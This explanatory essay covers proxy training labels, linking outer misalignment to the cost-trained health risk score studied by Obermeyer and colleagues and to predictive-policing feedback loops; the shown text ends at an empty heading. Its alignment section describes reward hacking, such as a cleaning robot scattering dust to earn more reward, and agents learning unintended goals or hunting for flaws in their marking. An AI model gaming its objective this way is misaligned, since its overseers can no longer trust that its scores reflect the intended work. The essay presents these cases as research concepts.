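# Proxy targets in algorithmic fairness and recommender-system criticism, and their relation to outer misalignment

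## Proxy targets and what alignment researchers call outer misalignment

Developers often train an AI system on something easy to record because nobody has a record of the thing they want. Suppose a school district can pay for after-school reading tuition for 200 of its 2,000 pupils, and it wants the places to go to the weakest readers. The district has never tested everyone's reading, but it logs visits to the reading-help desk. A contractor therefore trains a model to predict each pupil's visits next year from their grades, attendance and address, and the district offers tuition to the 200 pupils with the highest predictions. Two of the pupils read equally badly, and either would need six sessions at the desk to catch up. One lives round the corner and goes six times, while the other has to catch a bus at three o'clock and goes once. The model correctly predicts about six visits for the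 first pupil and about one for the second, so the second gets no tuition.

The number of visits is the model's *target variable*, or label, which is the quantity developers train a system to predict or maximise. Reading difficulty is the *construct*, the unobserved thing that people want a measurement to capture. The visit count is also a *proxy label* for reading difficulty, a recorded quantity that developers use as the target because nobody records the quantity they care about. The best-known real case is a health-care algorithm whose developers used spending on patients as the label for medical need.

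### Learning from a label

The contractor used supervised learning, which is also the method behind most of the risk scores that hospitals, lenders and courts use. Developers collect past cases, each with some inputs and a known label. A model with many adjustable parameters predicts the label for each case. A loss function turns the errors into a single number, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce that number. This procedure uses the label but not the developers' reasons for picking it.

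Write $y$ for the label, $c$ for the construct and $g$ for the gap between them, so that $y = c + g$. A model that minimises average squared error learns, for pupils with inputs $x$, roughly the average label among such pupils:

$$f(x) \approx E[y \mid x] = E[c \mid x] + E[g \mid x]$$

If the gap comes from clerical errors in the log that are as often too high as too low, the last term is close to zero and does no harm. For the bus pupils it averages minus five, and the model learns this along with everything else about them. A longer log only makes the model's estimate of the error more precise. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels of pupils they held back from training, which also misses the error because those labels have the same gap.

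In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that every objective function, the formula that a training procedure optimises, is a proxy, and that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task behind it. He adds that test data and benchmarks are also proxies, so a developer who checks a model against them is comparing one proxy with another.

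### Ranking a feed

A social-media or video feed uses the same kind of predictor many times over. The labels come from *engagement*, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares on earlier items. When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate items and predicts how likely that person is to click, like, reply and so on for each one. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company's staff have chosen, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals.

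The ranking can depend heavily on the weights. In an invented example, a cooking video has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a post that starts a quarrel has a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5, the cooking video scores 0.15 and the quarrel post scores 0.44, so the quarrel post ranks first. If a reply counts only 0.5, the scores are 0.105 and 0.08, and the order flips. The predictions are the same in both cases and could be perfectly accurate. The company presumably wants to find posts that users are glad to have seen, but no log contains that information. Staff therefore have to choose a proxy for it by deciding which behaviours to predict and how much weight to give each one.

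A feed also influences the data it is trained on, whereas the school district's model predicts visits without affecting what happens at the desk. The feed picks whatever it predicts will get the most engagement, and the next round of training data consists of people's reactions to those picks. People who make posts and videos can also see what does well and make more of it.

### Outer and inner misalignment

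*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers specify an objective and let a learning algorithm search for model parameters that score well on it, rather than writing the parameters by hand. Hubinger and colleagues call this objective the base objective. *Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. *Outer misalignment*, then, is a mismatch between the base objective and what the system's designers or users want.

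Most of the paper is about a different gap. Hubinger and colleagues argue that some trained models might themselves be optimisers, searching internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective of their own. No programmer writes that objective; training produces one that does well on the training cases. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making this internal objective match the base objective. Inner misalignment, a little more loosely, is any mismatch between the training objective and the goal the trained system pursues.

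In their example, developers train an agent in mazes by reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned reward. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. The developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to a blue door, but it might just as well go to a red object, because "reach something red" earned the same reward in training as "reach a door". If it goes to a red object, that is inner misalignment, because the reward was what the developers wanted but the agent learned something else.

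A small change to the maze example produces outer misalignment. Suppose the programmers wanted the agent to get out and rewarded it for going through doors, because doors usually lead out, but forgot that some doors open into cupboards. An agent that has learned exactly what the reward specifies will walk into a cupboard and receive the full reward.

The school district's model is outer misaligned in this sense. Under the 2019 definition, it cannot be inner misaligned because it does not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which are optimised during training but generally do not optimise anything themselves.

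They also define the outer gap by what the *programmers* intended, so there is no gap when a company gets exactly the behaviour it wanted, even if its users, or people who never used the product, are worse off. LaCroix treats this as a separate problem from a badly chosen objective. He asks whose goals count, and holds that one system can be well aligned for the firm that runs it and misaligned for the people it affects.

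*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the specified objective in ways its designers did not want. If developers reward a cleaning robot for every dusty floor it sweeps, it gets more reward by tipping the dust back out and sweeping again than by stopping. That looks like a plain case of outer misalignment. But *The Inner Alignment Problem*, an online version of a paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), uses nearly the same robot to illustrate inner misalignment. Training rewards that robot for cleaning, and the robot instead learns the goal of maximizing the number of sweeps. Someone who watched either robot scatter dust could not tell whether the fault lay in the reward or in the goal the robot had learned.

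Partly for reasons like this, some alignment researchers now find the distinction unnatural. Paul Christiano has said that he doesn't think one can look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner. Alex Turner quotes him in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* and goes further. Turner says a loss function shapes a network the way a chisel shapes a statue, and doesn't have to look like the result. He thinks that writing down an objective that would be safe for a very capable agent to maximise is unnecessary, and harder than the alignment problem itself. He argues that an agent that cares about high marks for making diamonds will look for mistakes in the marking, so he would rather train one that cares about diamonds.

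Turner's argument concerns agents that develop goals. It applies much less to a risk score or a feed's predictor, whose output is an estimate of the label. People act on that estimate directly, so the label does have to resemble what they want.

### Older warnings

People described this problem long before 2019, in fields that had little to do with one another. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

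The management scholar Steven Kerr found the same pattern among people. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated his 1975 article about organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. One insurer judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new employees soon learned the rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blamed, among other things, managers' fascination with "objective" criteria. He also allowed that some of the people handing out rewards may have been hypocritical, getting the behaviour they wanted all along. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can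 then be sensible.

Goodhart's law also dates from 1975. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces it to a speech on monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He suggested, half as a joke, that a pattern found in economic data is likely to break down once the authorities try to steer the economy by it. The popular version is broader and holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways this can happen. Alignment researchers have since built a formal model of over-optimisation that uses a content feed as its example.

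The psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

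Goodhart and Campbell both describe a measure that becomes unreliable once people use it to make decisions. The school district's visit count was flawed before anyone used it. No pupil gamed the log, and the bus pupil would have lost out even if the district had kept its method secret. If the district had announced the method, parents would have started sending their children to the desk, adding the problem Goodhart describes. Proxy targets can fail in either way, and the remedies differ. A better label fixes a measure that was flawed from the start, but people may well learn to game the better label too.

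### Who studies this

Fairness researchers study how algorithmic decisions treat different groups. Many trained in computer science or statistics, and they work with lawyers, sociologists and philosophers. Their main conference is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They typically ask whether a score that helps decide who gets a loan, bail or extra medical care makes worse errors for one group than for another, and who should be held responsible if it does. Fairness research is part of AI ethics, the wider field concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the present harms of AI.

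Critics of recommender systems (the software that picks items for feeds) are a looser group. Some built feeds at companies they have since left. Others are journalists, legal scholars, psychologists or communication researchers, so the criticism appears in newspaper investigations, books and testimony to legislatures as often as in computing conference proceedings. These critics tend to ask how ranking a feed by engagement affects its users and public life.

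Alignment researchers mostly come from machine learning, mathematics and philosophy, and work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the 2019 paper. They study how to get AI systems, above all ones far more capable than today's, to pursue what people intend. The field is part of AI safety, which also covers other catastrophic risks. LaCroix notes that alignment research grew out of theoretical worries about hypothetical superintelligent systems. Much of it now concerns existing models. Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and on the Alignment Forum, a website where readers vote and comment on posts. When Hubinger and colleagues posted their paper there in instalments, a commenter asked why they had left out one proposed remedy, and Hubinger added a footnote to the paper.

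A few people write in more than one of these fields. In his 2026 FAccT paper, LaCroix cites Kerr, uses arrest records as his example of a bad proxy, and puts that example under a heading that he says corresponds roughly to the outer alignment problem of Hubinger and colleagues.

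## Health spending used as a measure of medical need

Many hospitals in the United States run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating care. Because this care is expensive, hospitals use software that gives each patient a risk score to help decide who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the country each year.

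In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients who had the same score from a widely used algorithm. They traced the difference to the label, because the developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost. They did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals.

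### The hospital and its score

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 under risk-based contracts, in which the hospital bears some of the financial risk of their care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

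The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's primary care doctor some background from medical records and insurance claims and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Ideally a hospital would enrol the patients whom the programme would help most. This benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they predict need instead, which is easier.

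Vendors usually keep such algorithms secret, so outside researchers have to guess how they work. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, had the model's inputs, its scores and its objective, and could link them to each patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. They had no contact with the manufacturer until after the analysis. The inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

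### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because a count doesn't measure severity, Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on other studies of how these measures relate to mortality, rather than on deaths at this hospital, differences that large imply differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

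Obermeyer and colleagues then ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients were missing out on. They compared White patients above a threshold with Black patients below it and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, stopping when the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

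The simulation's 46.5% isn't quite the share that a corrected algorithm would produce. The swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year the score was predicting, information that a model wouldn't have when making its prediction. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a sick Black patient could replace a healthier White one, but a sick White patient below the threshold was never moved above it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained models to predict illness, the Black share of the top group was well below 46.5%, though well above 17.7%.

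### Accurate about cost

Calibration is the property that people given the same score turn out, on average, to have the same outcome. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome, a score is calibrated between Black and White patients when

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The definition does not specify the outcome $Y$. If $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions, the score fails, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had one more condition on average than White patients with the same score. If $Y$ is cost, the score roughly passes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

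A good prediction of cost can be a poor prediction of illness, even though sicker people generally cost more to treat. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

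The study did not test why this was so, and its explanations come from earlier research. Poor patients can find it hard to reach a clinic, leave work or arrange child care, even when they are insured. Black patients have long had less trust in the health system, which some researchers trace partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Some doctors also judge Black patients differently, for instance in estimating how much pain they can bear. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

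Whatever the mix of causes, hospital bills record only the care patients received and leave out care they needed but didn't get. The reading-help desk's visit log had the same gap, since it showed only the pupils who could get there.

### A linear illustration

An invented model shows how accuracy about cost turns into error about need. Suppose a patient's yearly cost $C$, in dollars, depends only on the number $n$ of chronic conditions and on $B$, which is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients:

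$$C = 3000 + 3600\,n - 1800\,B$$

$$n = \frac{C - 3000 + 1800\,B}{3600}$$

The second line rearranges the first. The $1,800 is rounded from the study's figure, and the other numbers are made up. Suppose also that the hospital's software predicts $C$ perfectly.

A White patient with a score of $17,400 then has four conditions, and a Black patient with the same score has on average four and a half. Going the other way, a White patient with four conditions gets a score of $17,400 and a Black patient with four conditions gets $15,600. If the hospital enrols everyone above $16,500, a White patient gets in with four conditions and a Black patient needs five. The difference in health at any given score is 1800/3600, or half a condition. Better prediction cannot shrink it, because the prediction is already perfect. (The real gap at the 97th percentile was twice as large, and real costs do not rise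 in a straight line.)

The actual model did not use $B$, since its developers excluded race. It did use the previous year's costs, procedures and prescriptions, which already reflected any care that a patient had gone without. This is probably why it predicted Black patients' costs so well. A cruder cost model that used only diagnoses might have treated Black patients better, because it would have predicted the same cost for equally ill Black and White patients and so overestimated the Black patients' costs.

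Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the disparity to the choice of training label. They define the resulting bias, usually called *label-choice bias*, as the difference between the prediction of an algorithm trained on an observed label and some unobserved optimal prediction. This error is systematic and often larger for one group. In the notation used earlier, with need expressed in dollars, the gap $g$ between label and construct is about $1,800 lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients.

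### Training on other labels

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on a random two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the remaining third.

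The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. It gives their share of the test sample's total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and the proportion of the group who were Black.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
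| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The other columns change much less, by 3 to 4.5 percentage points, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar. This slightly overstates the similarity, because patients picked by the chronic-conditions model account for about a quarter less spending than those picked by the cost model. That difference would matter to a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients.

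The middle row is harder for defenders of total cost to answer. Compared with the total-cost model, the avoidable-cost model selects patients who account for more of the emergency and hospital spending and more of the chronic illness, and it selects about 50% more Black patients. Care management saves money mainly by keeping people out of hospital, so even a hospital that cared only about savings would have reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label.

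### What the doctors changed

Doctors had a say in enrolment, so they could in principle have made up for the score's error. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

If the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate at each level of the score but picked patients at random within each level, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The doctors' choices therefore changed the share by less than one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level would have given a share of 26.9%. If the hospital had ignored the original score and enrolled the patients with the most predicted conditions, the share would have been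 29.2%.

Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. It does show that involving doctors made little difference to the outcome at this hospital.

### The case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label, because care management programmes exist partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs could well be the ones who benefit most. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer describes cost as a very efficient summary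 of health needs that is available in many data sets without any cleaning.

Medical need is harder to measure than spending because health has many dimensions and no single agreed metric. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, since a patient normally has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may miss some of their illnesses. If it does, the study understates the gap in need between the two groups.

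The argument for cost is weaker than it looks, however. The programmes raise spending on primary care and help at home, and their benefit comes from preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. A patient can be very expensive for reasons that a care manager can do nothing about.

The number of conditions a patient has doesn't show who would benefit from a care manager either. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the study adopts that assumption. Testing it would require measuring the programme's effect on different kinds of patient, which is the difficult problem the risk score was meant to avoid.

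### How the vendors responded

After completing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. With the same sample, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

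Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix label bias by changing what they train on, without any new statistical technique. The 84% reduction in bias gives limited support for this. It is based on illness among patients with equal scores, and the new label was partly a measure of illness, so we would expect an improvement. It also doesn't show how any patient fared afterwards.

In its public statement, however, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model "was highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading, Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said that the cost model was one of many data elements, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. At the hospital in the study, that knowledge had barely changed which patients entered the care program.

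UnitedHealth Group told the Star Tribune that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do". If so, the model is not outer misaligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and the mismatch is between the product and the job that hospitals gave it. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. In a news story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2019), Obermeyer blames the algorithm's instructions rather than its inner workings, saying, "The problem was what the algorithm was told to do." According to the same story, Optum had not commented on whether it would adopt the researchers' changes.

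It is unclear how many hospitals and insurers still use scores trained on cost. Writing soon after the study for the health-care company Evolent, Phatakwala said that health plans and providers across the country relied heavily on past spending to predict future spending and to allocate extra help. Some vendors examined their own products. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020), for example, tested its risk models for racial bias using the study's definition. Scientific American asked eight of the largest health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment. All of this evidence dates from the first year or so after the study. Risk-based contracts give hospitals a reason to want cost predictions, so it would be surprising if cost had disappeared as a training label.

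### What regulators did

New York was the first to act. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue, the state's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. They wrote that relying on past spending inherently favoured White patients, who had had better access to care. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes them as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". It isn't clear what came of the investigation. In July 2024 the state's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if a test showed a disproportionate effect on one group. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias,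 New York State says* describes that instruction as concerning underwriting and pricing, so it doesn't clearly apply to a score that a hospital uses to assign nurses.

The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took longer and used discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS issued a new rule under it (Federal Register, 2024), which includes a section, 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software. Another firm's note, Baker Donelson's *OCR Issues Dear Colleagues Letter Regarding AI in Medicine*, lists risk prediction and resource allocation among the uses the rule covers, so the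 rule seems to apply to care management scores.

Hospitals and other providers had to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools, and to comply by 1 May 2025. As the deadline approached, the American College of Radiology said that changing priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made it less clear whether the department would enforce the rule.

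Section 92.210 has nevertheless survived. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not include 92.210 among the affected provisions. In a press release of 1 June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination.

A change to the rules under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may matter more. Nobody accused Optum of intending to disadvantage Black patients, and its model did not use race as an input. The harm was a *disparate impact*, an unequal effect on a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Title VI bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes, and federal agencies long applied it to disparate impact as well as to intentional discrimination. A 2025 executive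 order set out to limit it to intentional discrimination. The Department of Labor removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in July 2026, as National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) reports. HHS has issued a final rule doing the same, which KFF discusses in *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS would now treat a score trained on cost as a breach of section 92.210 if nobody intended harm. State laws such as New York's may still cover unintended effects.

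HHS had also tried to tell clinicians more about the algorithms they use. It certifies the record-keeping software found in most hospitals and doctors' offices, and HHS (2023) announced the first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in that software. Clinicians were to get a consistent, basic set of information, known in the industry as a model card, for judging an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety. A developer that supplied a cost-trained score as part of certified software had to document it but did not have to change the label it was trained on, and the rule did not cover tools sold separately (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

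ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, published a new rule on 28 October 2026. The rule removes the model-card requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. It had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14. Developers may still have obligations under discrimination law, medical-device rules or their contracts with customers, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Once the change takes effect, a hospital that wants to know what its risk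 score was trained to predict may have to ask the vendor.

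## Arrests used as a measure of crime

The way police use their records affects what they record later, whereas a hospital's bills would look much the same with or without a risk score. If a department's software sends extra officers to a neighbourhood, they will find some offences there that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and the software then uses those records in its next forecast.

### What the police write down

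The police learn about a crime when somebody reports it or an officer sees it, so they miss many. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey of crime victims which suggests that people reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. The gap is probably wider for drug use, because neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to call the police. The number of recorded drug offences depends largely on where officers look.

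Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives an example from New York. In the 1990s the city's police adopted a "broken windows" strategy of pursuing minor offences, and shifted enforcement of the ban on public marijuana possession from the transit system and tourist areas towards public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for the offence rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Public marijuana smoking is unlikely to have increased twentyfold over the same period.

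Offending is therefore the construct here, and arrests and recorded incidents are proxy labels for it. *Place-based predictive policing* uses these records to forecast where crime will happen, so that a department can decide where to patrol. The best-known product, PredPol, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. A burglary, like an earthquake, raises the chance of another one nearby for a while. The software divides a city into small squares and estimates the crime rate in square $n$ at time $t$ as

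$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of past crimes there. Each past crime adds an amount that fades at a speed set by $\omega$, and $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. Officers get a map of the squares with the highest totals. The formula doesn't use race, but it includes only recorded crimes.

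Other tools score people. Judges and parole boards use several of these, including Northpointe's COMPAS, to assess how likely a defendant is to offend again. Such tools estimate the chance that a person will be arrested for a new offence within a set period after release. They also take the person's criminal record as an input, so arrests are both an input and the outcome being predicted.

### A simulation of Oakland

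Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what PredPol's published algorithm would do with drug crimes in Oakland, California, where the police were not using the software in this way. They checked the forecasts against an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. To make this estimate, they combined answers about drug use from a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city.

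Police records for 2010 showed drug arrests concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not White. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But the survey-based estimates showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city, with more users where more people lived.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

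Lum and Isaac's simulation first assumed that sending more officers to a square did not change the number of crimes recorded there. In a second run, they added 20% to the recorded crimes in every square the algorithm flagged and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because they assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, the run shows how a feedback loop would work but not how strong it is in a real city.

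Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, that people do not always take drugs at home, and that the company did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit she worked with. She said the article had simplified its description of the data, which also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, which she thought was more likely than dealing to happen near home. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the data with health surveys.

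The last answer is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the study about PredPol in practice. The comparison is also weakened by its use of a national survey, which cannot detect a neighbourhood where people use more drugs than their demographic profile would suggest, so the map looks even partly because of the method. That is very unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests, though.

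Five years later, The Markup (2021), a news outlet, worked with Gizmodo to analyse more than 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts delivered to dozens of American police agencies. They found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. According to The Markup's account of its method (2021), the company replied to this kind of criticism by pointing out that its algorithm uses no race data. That does not rule out bias, since Optum's health score was biased without using race, but the differences between neighbourhoods might also reflect real differences in burglary.

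### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why the loop occurs. Its simplest model has one police officer, two districts and an urn of balls in two colours, with one colour for each district. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. Ensign and colleagues set the goal that each district's share of the policing should equal its share of the crime.

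Suppose a department has 100 patrols a week to divide between North and South, and starts with 20 recorded crimes in each. A patrol finds a crime 50% of the time in North and 40% of the time in South, so North should get 50/90, or 55.6%, of the patrols. The department divides each week's patrols in proportion to all the crimes recorded so far. The table uses average results instead of random draws to keep the arithmetic simple.

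| End of week | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South | Share of next week's patrols for North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 52.9% |
| 2 | 71 | 59 | 54.9% |
| 3 | 99 | 77 | 56.3% |
| 4 | 127 | 94 | 57.4% |
| 10 | 305 | 192 | 61.3% |

For two weeks the department seems to be learning. In the third, North's share passes the correct figure and keeps rising. The cause is that the department counts North's higher crime rate twice. A patrol in North is more likely to find a crime, and North also gets more patrols because earlier ones found more crimes. If $n_N$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of recorded crimes and $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_S$ the true rates, North's expected share of new records is

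$$\frac{n_N\lambda_N}{n_N\lambda_N + n_S\lambda_S}$$

when it should be $\lambda_N/(\lambda_N+\lambda_S)$.

Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the district with more crime gets all the policing, however small the difference. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the district with the 11% rate. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and the odds of each split depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

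Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. In the invented example, North would still have only a little over 70% of the patrols after 100 weeks, because the old records hold its share down. Discarding old records makes the problem worse by speeding up the shift. If the department used only the previous week's records, the ratio of North's patrols to South's would grow by a quarter every week, and North would have 90% of all patrols after ten weeks. PredPol also gives recent crimes more weight than old ones.

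Reports from residents dampen the effect because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, and residents report crimes at the true rates, then the formula of Ensign and colleagues, applied to the invented rates, gives North a long-run share of 58.3%. This is still wrong, but only by about three percentage points.

### Correcting for the patrols

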